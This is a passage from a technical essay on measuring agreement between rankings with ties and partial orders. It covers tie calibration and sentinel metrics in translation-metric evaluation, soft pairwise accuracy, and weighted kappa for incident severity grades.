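The perfect result depends on the assumption, stated by Brandenburg and colleagues, that people will "accept any order, which does not contradict their preferences". A metric that produces one number per translation can only order two translations or tie them, and either answer is wrong if they are incomparable. It therefore seems unfair to criticise m2 for reporting differences in quality where none exist. The criticism is stronger against a user who takes the gap between two of m2's scores as evidence that one translation is better.

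A serious weakness of the nearest-neighbour distance is that it also gives a constant metric a perfect 0, because all 720 complete rankings of six items are linear extensions of a ranking that ties everything. It also breaks the triangle inequality, since a ranking and its reverse are both at distance 0 from the constant metric but as far from each other as possible. The nearest-neighbour distance is safe only if every metric has to produce a complete ranking, or if the evaluator also reports how many pairs each metric ordered. The Hausdorff distance puts the constant metric at 9, so it doesn't have this problem, but it leaves m2 at 6 whether the four translations are equal or incomparable.

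*Partial order similarity based on mutual information* (2016) describes a distance that is zero whenever two Hasse diagrams have the same structure, whichever items are in them. Such a distance is of little use for testing a metric. For example, h and m1 both consist of a group of four with two single items above it, so the distance between them would be 0 even though they rank different translations first.

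### Why partial orders are hard to compare

For weak orders, the nearest-neighbour distance is D, the number of reversed pairs. This does not hold for partial orders in general, because the order of one pair can restrict the order of another.

For example, among the three incidents from MIT's tracker, the airplane incident is worse than the warehouse incident, and the children's incident is incomparable to both. Suppose a model ranks the warehouse incident as the most severe, then the children's incident, then the airplane incident. This ranking contradicts the grades on only one pair, airplane and warehouse, but its nearest-neighbour distance is 2. At least one more pair has to differ because every linear extension puts the airplane incident before the warehouse incident, so the children's incident can't come both after the warehouse incident and before the airplane incident, as it does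 in the model's ranking.

The Hausdorff distance also behaves differently here. These are the three rankings that agree with the grades:

| Ranking, most severe first | Nearest-neighbour | Kendall with penalty p | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, children, warehouse | 0 | 2p | 1 |
| Airplane, warehouse, children | 0 | 2p | 2 |
| Children, airplane, warehouse | 0 | 2p | 2 |

The Hausdorff distance favours the ranking that puts the children's incident in the middle, because that ranking is at most one swap away from any other permitted ranking. This is a sensible hedge for someone who thinks a true order exists but doesn't know it. If the incidents are incomparable, though, the middle position is no more accurate than the other two.

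With three incidents, it is easy to check every linear extension. For larger sets, Brandenburg and colleagues proved that deciding whether a complete ranking is within a given nearest-neighbour distance of a partial order is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm is fast in every case. The same question for the Hausdorff distance is coNP-complete. The classes differ because one close enough linear extension proves that the nearest-neighbour distance is small, while one distant extension proves that the Hausdorff distance is large. For two weak orders on n items, both distances can be computed in about n log n steps.

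The second hardness result follows from the first. On each pair, a linear extension agrees with either a given ranking or its reverse, but not both. Its distances from the two therefore add up to the total number of pairs, so the linear extension farthest from a ranking is the one nearest to its reverse. In the incident example, the model's ranking had a nearest-neighbour distance of 2, so its reverse (airplane, children, warehouse) has a Hausdorff distance of 3 − 2 = 1, as in the table.

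The partial orders in the proof consist of separate chains of 12 items, with a complete order inside each chain and none between chains. An evaluator would get something similar by ranking models within each of many specialised fields and never comparing across fields.

Brandenburg and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a linear extension of the partial order at most twice as far from the ranking as the nearest one. The algorithm first orders each pair that the partial order leaves unordered as the ranking does. This may create cycles, which it then tries to remove by reversing as few of these choices as possible.

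The other way is to use a more regular kind of partial order. In an interval order, each item has an interval of plausible values, and one item beats another only if its whole interval lies above the other's. *The Nearest Neighbor Spearman Footrule Distance for Bucket, Interval, and Partial Orders* (Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier, 2011) gives a linear-time algorithm for the nearest-neighbour footrule distance between a complete ranking and an interval order. The algorithm fills the positions from first to last, considering an item only after placing every item that beats it. If the current position is at or past one of these items' positions in the complete ranking, that item goes next. Otherwise, the algorithm takes the item whose interval ends first. For partial orders in general, computing this distance is NP-complete too.

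Merging several partial orders into one consensus ranking is harder still. Under the nearest-neighbour distance, one voter is easy because any linear extension of that voter's order will do, but the problem is NP-complete for two voters. Under the Hausdorff distance, the best ranking for one voter is the one at the centre of all the linear extensions, like the ranking with the children's incident in the middle, so even this case was an open problem for Brandenburg and colleagues.

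### Treating the human ranking as the target

All the distances so far are symmetric, so swapping the human scores and the metric's scores doesn't change the distance. But in an evaluation, a human tie may mean that any order is acceptable, while a tie from the metric means that the metric failed to order the items.

The error measure that Raman and Joachims used for student projects reflects this difference by counting a tie in the prediction as half an error and a tie in the target as no error. As a percentage of the largest possible error, the error is 0% for m2, 6% for m3, 11% for m1 and 50% for a constant metric. A random ranking also has an expected error of 50%.

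Raman and Joachims also treat ties as indifference when they combine the students' rankings. In one of their models, the probability of a student's ranking falls as its distance from the true ranking grows. If the student's ranking contains ties, they add up the probabilities of all the complete rankings that agree with it. If a student ties every project, this sum is the same for every possible true ranking, so the student has no influence on the result.

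Their class of about 170 students also helps show what counts as a large error. Most methods of combining the students' grades had errors of 20% to 30% against the final staff grades. When Raman and Joachims compared the teaching assistants with one another, the average error was 34.0% for project reports and 47.5% for poster presentations, which is close to guessing. They attribute part of this to assistants using the grading scale differently. A metric with an error of 30% might therefore agree with the humans about as well as they agree with each other.

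### Ties and missing items together

Sometimes two items have no order because nobody compared them, for example when each annotator saw only a few of the answers. Escobedo, Yoo and Skolfield (2018), in *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings*, propose a coefficient that distinguishes these missing comparisons from ties.

Escobedo and colleagues build on a distance that Kemeny and Snell derived from a list of properties a fair distance should have. In the units Escobedo and colleagues use, this distance adds 1 for each pair of items that the two rankings put in opposite orders and 1/2 for each pair that only one ranking ties, so it equals K(1/2). The corresponding correlation, tau-x, uses a label for each ordered pair of items (i, j) in each ranking. The label is +1 if i ranks above j or ties with it, and −1 if i ranks below j. Tau-x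 is the sum of the products of the two rankings' labels, divided by n(n − 1). A pair that both rankings tie adds as much as a pair they order the same way, and a pair that only one ranking ties adds nothing.

Tau-x is therefore the same as HTIES, so the translation workshop's formula already had a set of axioms supporting it. Unlike tau-b, tau-x equals 1 when both rankings tie every item.

Tau-x can give a counterintuitive consensus when judges rank different numbers of items. Escobedo and colleagues give an example with five items and ten judges. Nine judges each rank two items: three put item 1 above item 2, two put item 2 above item 3, two put item 3 above item 4, and two put item 4 above item 5. The tenth judge ties all five. The obvious consensus is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, but the ranking with the highest total tau-x ties all the items, because it agrees with the tenth judge on ten pairs, while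 the obvious ranking agrees with only nine pairwise judgments, one from each of the other judges.

They fix this by labeling a pair 0 if either item is missing and dividing by the number of pairs of items that both rankings include. Each judge can then contribute at most 1 to the total. The obvious ranking gets a total of 9, the all-ties ranking gets 1, and the tenth judge no longer outvotes the others.

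Escobedo and colleagues prove that no other coefficient satisfies all their axioms, but the proof is only as persuasive as the axioms. One axiom requires that swapping the two rankings not change the result. Anyone who thinks human ties and metric ties deserve different treatment will reject it, and Raman and Joachims' measure violates it. Weighting every judge equally is another drawback, because a judge who compared one pair carelessly counts as much as one who carefully ranked fifty items. The method also can only mark whole items as missing, so it cannot represent a judge who ranked A above B and C above D but never compared items across the two pairs.

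### Predictions that may abstain

A system that predicts rankings can also leave some pairs unordered on purpose, because it is unsure about them. Researchers who study such systems usually report two numbers. Correctness is the balance of right and wrong answers among the pairs that the system orders, and completeness is the share of the target's ordered pairs on which it commits itself:

- correctness = (C − D) / (C + D)
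- completeness = (C + D) / (C + D + Tm)

Here Tm includes every pair that the target orders and the system doesn't, whether the system calls it a tie or abstains. Correctness equals gamma.

| | m1 | m2 | m3 | Constant metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Completeness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

Metric m3 is the same as m1 except that it abstains on translations 5 and 6, the only pair m1 gets wrong. Abstaining raises correctness from 0.78 to 1.00 and lowers completeness from 1.00 to 0.89. The constant metric, which gets a perfect score under the nearest-neighbour distance, has a completeness of zero. Multiplying correctness by completeness gives the formula that the translation workshop used from 2014 to 2016, but the product doesn't show whether a system got pairs wrong or abstained on them.

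Neither measure penalises m2 for ordering the four tied translations, so the two are suitable only if human ties mean indifference or missing information. If the ties mean equality, the precision and recall for ties from the previous section are more informative.

A system that abstains must also keep its answers consistent. Suppose it assigns a probability of 70% to A being better than B, 70% to B being better than C, and 60% to A being better than C. If it answers only when the probability is at least 65%, it will order the first two pairs and abstain on the third. The result isn't a partial order, because the first two answers imply that A is better than C. The system has to either add that answer or raise its threshold above 70%, which withdraws the other two.

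### Rank-biased overlap

Every measure so far gives a mistake at the bottom of a ranking the same weight as one at the top. This is often wrong for evaluation, where people care most about which system or answer comes first. Rank-biased overlap, which Webber and colleagues developed for comparing search engines, gives more weight to differences near the top. It also works when two rankings contain different items or when only the beginning of each is available.

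At each depth d, the agreement between two rankings is the number of items that appear in the top d of both, divided by d. Rank-biased overlap is the weighted average of these agreements, with weight (1 − q)q^(d − 1) at depth d. The number q, called persistence, lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller q puts more weight on the top. (It is usually written p, but it is unrelated to the penalty for ties.) Identical rankings get 1, and rankings with no items in common get 0.

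A tie causes difficulty when the depth cuts through a group. In h, translation 6 is first, translation 5 is second and the other four share third place, so it is unclear which translations belong to the top three. Corsi and Urbano describe three solutions:

- The w-variant, from Webber and colleagues, puts the whole group at its highest rank. The top three of h then contains all six translations, and the agreement is twice the number of shared items divided by the combined size of the two sets.
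- The a-variant averages over every way to break the ties. Each of the four translations takes third place in a quarter of the cases, so it counts as one quarter of an item at depth 3.
- The b-variant uses the same fractions but adjusts the divisor for the information lost to ties, as tau-b does. Identical rankings then get 1 even if they contain ties.

With q = 0.9, and full agreement at every depth beyond the sixth, the results for the example are:

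| Variant | m1 | m2 | m3 | Copy of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.900 | 0.952 | 0.967 | 1.000 |
| a | 0.852 | 0.952 | 0.902 | 0.952 |
| b | 0.900 | 0.974 | 0.971 | 1.000 |

Metric m2 beats m1 under every variant, at any persistence. This holds even under the w-variant, which treats ties as real equality, because m1 puts the wrong translation first, while m2's six broken ties are all lower down. The best metric overall is m3 under the w-variant and m2 under the other two. Under the a-variant, m2 does as well as a perfect copy of the human scores, as it did on tau-a.

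Corsi and Urbano associate the a-variant with comparisons against a reference ranking and the b-variant with comparisons that have no reference. Both variants assume that a strict order exists behind the ties. The w-variant is therefore the better choice when the tied translations really are equal, even though human scores serve as a reference in meta-evaluation.

Many researchers break ties before they compare rankings, either at random or by an arbitrary rule such as the order of document IDs. Breaking ties at random adds noise. An arbitrary rule is worse because it puts tied items in the same order in both rankings, which makes the rankings look more alike than they are. Corsi and Urbano calculated rank-biased overlap both ways for web-search and synthetic rankings. The two scores differed enough to show at two decimal places in 10% of the web-search comparisons and 66% of the synthetic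 ones.

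## Thresholds that turn scores into ties

Pairwise accuracy gives a metric credit for correct ties, but a metric that predicts decimal scores hardly ever produces one, while a language model that uses only a few score levels ties pairs all the time. Deutsch and colleagues counted the ties among translations of the same source sentence in the 2022 workshop data:

| Share of pairs tied | Human experts | Metric-X | COMET-22 | MaTESe | GEMBA-GPT-3.5 | GEMBA-GPT-4 |
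|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 53% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 71.9% | 60.3% | 69.6% |
| Chinese–English | 42% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 39.6% | 56.6% | 46.9% |
| English–Russian | 44% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 80.8% | 50.9% | 60.1% |

Metric-X and COMET-22 predict decimal scores. MaTESe marks errors and adds up their weights, and the two GEMBA metrics prompt a GPT model for a score.

On the English-to-German data, a metric that never produces ties can't exceed an accuracy of 0.47, even if it correctly orders every pair that isn't truly tied. This limit doesn't apply to MaTESe, which produces many ties. An obvious fix is to treat two translations as tied when their scores are close enough, but someone then has to choose the threshold.

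### Tie calibration

Deutsch and colleagues let the data choose the tie threshold, in a procedure they call tie calibration:

1. For every pair of translations of the same sentence, compute the absolute difference between the metric's two scores.
2. Sort the pairs from the smallest difference to the largest.
3. Start with a threshold of 0, so that only exact ties count, and compute the pairwise accuracy.
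4. Raise the threshold to the next difference on the list. Each pair with that difference becomes a tie, which is correct if the humans also tie the pair and wrong otherwise. Compute the accuracy again.
5. Continue to the end of the list and keep the threshold that gave the highest accuracy.

Each metric gets one threshold for the whole dataset, not one per sentence. Sorting the pairs of translations takes up most of the search time. Comparing translations of different sentences as well can produce hundreds of millions of pairs, so Deutsch and colleagues search only a sample in that case. In 30 runs with a 10% sample, the threshold was off by at most 0.0025 and the accuracy by less than 0.0001.

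The six translations from the earlier sections have human scores h = [0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2], and their scores on the two original metrics are m1 = [0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1] and m2 = [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. A new metric, m5 = [0, 1, 2, 3, 7, 12], ranks the translations in the same order as m2 but puts larger gaps before the last two.

| Threshold | m1 | m2 | m5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.93** | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.67 | **0.67** | 0.80 |
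| 2 | 0.40 | **0.67** | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | **1.00** |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

At a threshold of 1, m2 ties its five pairs of neighbours. The humans tie three of these pairs but order translation 4 against 5 and 5 against 6. m2 therefore gains three correct answers and loses two, which raises its total from 9 to 10 out of 15 pairs. No other threshold gives a higher total. For m5, a threshold of 3 ties exactly the pairs that the humans tie.

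Since m2 and m5 rank the translations identically, every version of Kendall's tau gives them the same score, but their calibrated accuracies are 0.67 and 1.00. Calibrated accuracy therefore depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. This is probably an improvement, because a tiny gap between two scores carries some information about how similar the translations are. However, it assumes that a gap of a given size means the same thing everywhere on the metric's scale. Deutsch and colleagues also tried relative differences and found little change.

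Calibrating a tie threshold is safe only with a measure that penalises false ties. The 2013 variant of tau ignores every tie, so a threshold could raise a metric's score by turning pairs the metric ranked in the wrong order into ties.

### The 2022 results

The choice of measure changed the 2022 English-to-German ranking drastically. Deutsch and colleagues compared 18 metrics, including a constant metric that ties every pair. Ranks are in brackets:

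| Metric | Tau-b | 2010 tau | Accuracy, no threshold | Calibrated accuracy | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 0.325 (11) | 0.605 (1) | 0.04 |
| COMET-22 | 0.258 (5) | 0.366 (2) | 0.325 (12) | 0.594 (3) | 0.11 |
| MaTESe | 0.281 (2) | −0.459 (16) | 0.582 (1) | 0.582 (4) | 0 |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 0.322 (1) | −0.367 (15) | 0.567 (3) | 0.573 (6) | 4 |
| Constant metric | 0.000 (17) | −1.000 (18) | 0.534 (4) | 0.534 (18) | 0 |

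GEMBA-GPT-4 ranks first under tau-b, fifteenth under the 2010 tau and sixth under calibrated accuracy. It falls to fifteenth because the 2010 variant counts a metric's tie as a reversal when the human scores differ. When Deutsch and colleagues broke MaTESe's ties at random, its score on that variant rose from −0.459 to about 0.15, although random choices add no information about quality. Doing the same for COMET-22 raised its score by only about 0.005, because it had so few ties.

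Calibration raised Metric-X's accuracy by 28 points and left MaTESe's unchanged. It also moved the constant metric from fourth place to last. A large enough threshold makes any metric tie every pair, so no metric can score below the constant metric's 0.534 on the data used for calibration. A score of 0.55 on this dataset is therefore close to the worst possible. REUSE, a metric whose tau-b was negative, also scored 0.534, and the best score was only 7 points higher, at 0.605.

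### Gaming through undefined groups

MaTESe placed second on tau-b partly because the workshop left undefined values out of the averages. This left 773 usable sentences for MaTESe and 1,133 for Metric-X. On those 773 sentences, Metric-X had the higher tau-b, 0.296 against 0.281.

To show how a developer could exploit this, Deutsch and colleagues divided the range of Metric-X's scores into equal-width buckets and replaced each score with its bucket number. Translations of similar quality often landed in the same bucket. For the hardest sentences, all the translations could end up tied, which left tau-b undefined and removed those sentences from the average. With few buckets, tau-b rose sharply even though the new scores contained less information. Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem because it is always defined.

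### Thresholds do not transfer well

If the threshold measured the smallest difference in quality that a metric can detect, it would be similar from one dataset to the next. Deutsch and colleagues tested this with the metric BLEURT-20, using workshop data from 2021 and 2022. For English to German, the best threshold changed by 0.03 between the years, and using the other year's threshold changed the accuracy by about 2%. For Chinese to English, the best threshold in 2021 was almost zero, and neither year's threshold worked well on the other year's data. Deutsch and colleagues suspect the cause is the share of pairs that human raters scored as ties, which they put at 23% in 2021 and 41% in 2022.

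That share varies a lot. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) reports that for English to German it was 15% in 2020, 45% in 2021, 53% in 2022 and 23% in 2023. The 2023 drop may be due to the workshop's switch from sentences to whole paragraphs for that language pair, since a paragraph has more room for errors. But the share also fell from 42% to 24% for Chinese to English, which had no such switch. Ties were expected to increase steadily as translation systems improved, but in at least that year they did not.

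A calibrated threshold depends on both the metric and the test set, so Metric-X's threshold of 0.04 doesn't make every difference below 0.04 meaningless.

Deutsch and colleagues nevertheless fit the threshold on the same data that they use to rank the metrics. They argue that every metric gets the same treatment and that other evaluations have also optimised on the test set. Evaluations of speech translation, for example, have used the sentence boundaries that best fit the reference translation. Fitting one number to more than 100,000 pairs is unlikely to cause much overfitting in the usual sense. The more serious problem is that the fitting helps some metrics much more than others.

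### Sentinel metrics

Perrella and colleagues demonstrated this with "sentinel metrics", their name for metrics built so that a fair evaluation should not rank them highly. They took GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe, whose scores have only a few levels, and added tiny random noise to every score. The noise was too small to reverse the order of two different scores, so it only put tied translations in a random order. A fair evaluation should rank each noisy copy no higher than its original.

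They then removed tied or ordered pairs at random from the 2023 Chinese-to-English data, creating 13 test sets in which the humans tied between 0% and 68% of the pairs. Where human ties were rare, the noisy copies did much better than the originals. With no human ties, the noisy GEMBA-MQM would have ranked second and the original second to last. As the share of human ties rose, the scores of the copies and the originals converged.

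The reason is that a threshold can add ties but can't remove them. Suppose that humans tie a share t of the pairs that GEMBA-MQM ties. Keeping those ties gives an accuracy of t on these pairs, and breaking them at random gives (1 − t)/2, so random order is better whenever t is below one third. The original metric always keeps its ties, but the noisy copy allows the random order when that helps, and a threshold slightly larger than the noise restores the ties when it doesn't. Adding ties is also harder for a metric with few levels, because raising the threshold by one level ties many pairs at once, as m1's fall from 0.93 to 0.67 shows. In the experiment, the best threshold for GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe stayed at 0 until humans tied 39% of the pairs.

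Choosing the threshold on separate data does not solve this. Perrella and colleagues set aside 20% of the test set for calibration, varied the share of human ties in it and measured accuracy on the other 80%. Metrics with continuous scores did relatively worse when the two parts had very different shares of ties, so the ranking depended on how closely the shares matched. They still prefer separate data because it at least prevents a metric from fitting the exact share of ties in the test set, but they don't claim that it is fair. They suggest that future work determine what a score difference means for each metric and fix the threshold in advance.

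This critique is convincing for comparisons between the two kinds of metric when human ties are rare. It matters less for comparisons between two continuous metrics, or for data like the 2022 English-to-German set, where humans tied more than half of the pairs. If each metric could break its own ties at random whenever that raised its accuracy, the noisy copies would lose their advantage, but metrics like COMET-22 would keep some of theirs because they order close scores better than random.

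Another of the sentinels helps show which pairs should be compared. Its only input is the source sentence, so it gives every translation of that sentence the same score and can't judge any of them. When Perrella and colleagues pooled all the Chinese-to-English translations and calculated a single Pearson correlation, this sentinel ranked in the fourth-highest group of metrics, three groups above GEMBA-MQM, because it had learned which sentences are hard to translate. When they compared only translations of the same sentence, it fell to the bottom group and GEMBA-MQM rose to the top. Translations of different sentences are arguably incomparable for this purpose, and treating them as ordered rewards a metric for something other than judging translations.

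### Ties that do not form groups

A threshold also produces a different kind of order than the human scores do. With a threshold of 1, m2 ties translation 2 with both 1 and 3, but ranks 3 above 1. These ties behave like the neighbouring cups of coffee in the first section. "Better than" is still a partial order, of the type Luce called a semiorder, which is an interval order whose intervals all have the same width.

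A thresholded metric can perfectly reproduce the separate groups of translations that humans tied only if its scores cluster, as m5's do. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold gives no overall ranking of the translations. This doesn't affect the accuracy, which considers one pair at a time, but it affects anyone using the threshold to sort translations into quality levels.

Rounding the scores would produce proper groups. But two nearly identical scores on opposite sides of a rounding boundary would then count as different, while two scores at opposite ends of the same bucket would count as equal.

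For Metric-X on Chinese to English, the new ties were mostly between translations with high scores, which suggests that the threshold works mainly by identifying pairs of error-free translations. Deutsch and colleagues therefore propose a more promising approach, which uses one cutoff to decide which translations are perfect and then calibrates a threshold for the rest. All translations above the cutoff would be tied, just as most human ties are between translations judged error-free.

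### Correlating differences instead

An evaluator can also avoid thresholds by using the size of each difference. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, propose Pairwise Difference Pearson. For each pair of translations of the same sentence, it takes the difference between the human scores and the difference between the metric's scores. It then pools the pairs from all sentences and calculates one Pearson correlation between the two lists of differences. A human tie is a difference of 0, so the correlation falls very little if the metric gives the two translations slightly different scores.

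With only one sentence, this is the same as the Pearson correlation of the original scores. In the six-item example it is 0.71 for m1, 0.83 for m2 and 0.98 for m5. m2 is again ahead of m1 because swapping the two best translations lowers the correlation more than spreading out the four worst.

Deutsch also led the work on tie calibration, so this proposal is the closest thing to a reply to the sentinel critique, and in it Dilanni and Deutsch concede much of that critique. One of Perrella and colleagues' sentinels is given only the translation, without the source, so it can judge fluency but not accuracy. On the 2024 English-to-German data, it ranked 6th of 26 by calibrated accuracy and 16th by the new measure. Dilanni and Deutsch also treated repeat annotations by human experts as if they were metrics. On the 2023 English-to-German data, the two repeat rounds ranked 5th and 8th by calibrated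 accuracy, behind several automatic metrics, but 1st and 2nd by the new measure.

To find the cause, they built an artificial metric for each type of translation error, and each metric detected every error of its type and nothing else. Calibrated accuracy tended to favour the metrics for frequent errors, while the new measure favoured those for errors with a high average weight. The correlation with error weight was 0.30 for calibrated accuracy and 0.74 for the new measure. This makes sense because one minor error is enough to break a tie, and a broken tie counts as much as a large difference.

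A single extreme score can distort the new measure, which also doesn't show whether a metric can identify equally good translations. Calibrated accuracy is still a more direct measure of that ability, but its scores need a baseline for comparison. On the same 2024 data, a metric that tied every pair got 0.429, BLEU and chrF, two long-established metrics that count overlapping text, both got 0.431, and the best metric got 0.542.

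### Soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems

When researchers compare whole translation systems, they average each system's scores over many sentences. Exact ties almost disappear, but some of the differences are too small to trust. Ordinary pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs for which the metric and the humans prefer the same system, and it counts a clear win and a near tie equally.

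Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, replace each yes-or-no preference with a p-value. To compare systems i and j, they randomly swap the two systems' scores on some of the sentences and recalculate the difference between the averages. They do this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which i's lead is at least as large as its real lead. A value near 0 means that i is clearly better, a value near 1 means that j is clearly better, and a value near 0.5 means that the scores don't separate them. If p_h is the p-value from the human scores and p_m the one from the metric, then:

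soft pairwise accuracy = the average of 1 − |p_h − p_m| over all pairs of systems

These invented cases show how it differs from ordinary pairwise accuracy:

| Human p-value | Metric p-value | Ordinary credit | Soft credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the fourth case, the humans slightly prefer one system and the metric rates the other slightly better. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a complete failure, while the soft version counts it as near agreement that the systems are tied.

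The change also separates metrics that used to tie. The 14 systems in the 2022 English-to-German data form 91 pairs, so ordinary accuracy can take only 92 values. The 21 metrics that Thompson and colleagues compared had just 11 different scores, and five metrics shared the same score. With soft pairwise accuracy, all 21 metrics had different scores, and 163 of the 210 pairs of metrics differed significantly, up from 108. Soft pairwise accuracy was also more stable when they left out some of the translation systems. These results don't prove that the new ranking of metrics is more correct, and Thompson and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true ranking.

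A drawback of soft pairwise accuracy is that p-values depend on the amount of data. Two systems can have a human p-value near 0.5 because they are equally good or because the experts rated too few sentences. In the second case, a metric that correctly identifies the better system loses credit if its p-value is further from 0.5 than the human one. Soft pairwise accuracy therefore rewards a metric for reproducing the uncertainty of a particular human evaluation, which only partly overlaps with being right about the systems.

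### Current practice at the translation workshop

WMT adopted soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems in 2024. It used the same measure in 2025, along with calibrated accuracy for individual translations (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). The organisers kept tie calibration despite the sentinel critique, and included two of the sentinels among the baselines.

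The human data changed more than the measures did. For 14 of the 16 language pairs in 2025, annotators marked errors and then chose a score on a slider from 0% to 100%, instead of having a formula calculate it from the errors. Ties between slider positions are probably less meaningful than ties between translations without errors. The organisers also had people rate only the half of the source texts whose translations differed most, which probably removed many real ties.

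The two measures ranked the metrics very differently in 2025. Strong language models led on whole systems, but on individual translations the top three groups consisted of older baselines that compare a translation with a human reference. One of these baselines was chrF, which had barely beaten a constant metric on the 2024 English-to-German data. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis. Until someone explains it, the ranking for individual translations is weak evidence that chrF is a better judge than a language model.

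In the first evaluation task for its 2026 conference, WMT now asks systems to mark the errors in a translation rather than predict a score, and provides data for 21 language pairs (WMT, 2026). Marked errors make some ties easier to interpret, since readers can see when two translations are tied because neither has any errors marked.

Researchers still use both measures to study metrics that output scores. *PEAR* (2026) reports them for a metric that takes two translations together as input and predicts their difference in quality. An earlier metric of this type, MT-Ranker, could only indicate which translation was better. PEAR's output can approach 0 for translations of similar quality, but it is continuous, so it needs a threshold to determine which values count as ties.

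## Severity grades and capability tiers

Evaluators who use a grading scale decide which differences to ignore before they grade, whereas a tie threshold is applied after scoring. Severity grades, such as the levels in MIT's incident tracker, give an order but no distances, and they don't separate incidents at the same level. If someone sorts 1,000 incidents evenly into five levels, about a fifth of all pairs share a level, and an uneven split raises that fraction. Few of those incidents are likely to be exactly equally severe, so most ties in severity grades probably hide real differences.

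Evaluators usually want to know whether a judge gives each incident the right grade, and correct ordering doesn't guarantee that. A judge who grades every incident one level too low still orders every pair correctly. Evaluators therefore usually measure agreement on grades with Cohen's kappa rather than a version of Kendall's tau.

### Unweighted and weighted kappa

Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce. Let P_o be the share of items that two raters grade identically. To find the chance agreement P_e, multiply the two raters' shares for each grade and add up the products. Then:

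kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Suppose humans have graded 100 incidents on four levels of severity, with 25 at each level, and two judges also put 25 incidents at each level. Judge X gives the right grade 80 times and is three levels off the other 20 times, so it grades ten of the mildest incidents as the most severe and ten of the most severe as the mildest. Judge Y is right only 60 times, but its 40 errors are all by one level. Chance agreement is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25 for both judges, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.73 for X and (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.47 for Y.

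Unweighted kappa counts every error equally. Weighted kappa assigns a cost to each combination of grades:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed cost) / (average cost expected by chance)

If every error has a penalty of 1, this is the same as the first formula. Quadratic kappa sets the penalty to the square of the distance, so errors of one, two and three levels have penalties of 1, 4 and 9. Here, the 16 combinations of two grades would be equally likely by chance. Six of them are one level apart, four are two apart and two are three apart, so the expected penalty is (6 × 1 + 4 × 4 + 2 × 9)/16 = 2.5. The average observed penalty is 0.20 × 9 = 1.8 for X and 0.40 × 1 = 0.4 for Y.

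| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grades | 80 | 60 |
| Size of each error | 3 levels | 1 level |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Linear kappa (costs 1, 2, 3) | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Quadratic kappa (costs 1, 4, 9) | 0.28 | 0.84 |

This changes which judge is better. Since the expected penalty is the same for both judges, only the total penalty for their errors matters. Y makes twice as many errors as X, so Y is better whenever a three-level error carries more than twice the penalty of a one-level error. That condition seems easy to accept for severity grades, because X rates some of the worst incidents as negligible.

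Pair counts also favour Y, and they require no assumption about the distances between levels. Suppose Y swaps ten incidents at level 1 with ten at level 2, and ten at level 3 with ten at level 4. Its pairwise accuracy is then 0.72, compared with 0.66 for X, and its tau-b is 0.73, compared with 0.33. Large errors put more pairs in the wrong order, because an incident moved from the bottom level to the top is ranked above all the incidents in between.

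Pair counts can't detect a judge that is consistently too lenient. On a five-level scale with 25 incidents at each of levels 2 to 5, a judge that grades every incident one level too low has a pairwise accuracy of 1.00, a quadratic kappa of 0.71 and an unweighted kappa of −0.23. If a company must act when an incident reaches level 5, this judge is useless because it never gives that grade.

### The spacing between grades

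Quadratic kappa treats the numbers of the grades as real quantities. This is easier to see in another form of its formula:

quadratic kappa = 2 × covariance / (variance of human grades + variance of judge's grades + squared difference of their averages)

When both sides use each grade equally often, this is the ordinary Pearson correlation. The last term in the divisor lowers the result for a judge who is too harsh or too lenient.

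*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of research on automated marking, reports that quadratic kappa was the most common measure in that field and describes it as well suited to essays "where score distances are meaningful". Incident grades often don't meet that condition. Suppose each level stands for ten times as much harm as the one below, giving the four levels values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and all 40 of Y's errors are between the top two levels. If errors are weighted by the squared difference in harm, kappa is 0.43 for X and 0.08 for Y. X now does better than Y, although the order of the grades and the number of levels by which each judge misses haven't changed.

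Ordinal Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, calculates the distance between levels from the data. The distance between two levels is the number of ratings that fall between them plus half of those in the two levels, and the penalty for confusing them is the square of this distance, so renumbering the levels doesn't change the result. When all levels have the same number of ratings, the results for X and Y are again 0.28 and 0.84. But severe incidents are usually rare. If 70% of incidents are at level 1, 20% at level 2, 9% at level 3 and 1% at level 4, alpha penalizes confusing the bottom two levels 81 times as heavily as confusing the top two, whereas someone who cares most about catastrophes would want the heavier penalty at the top.

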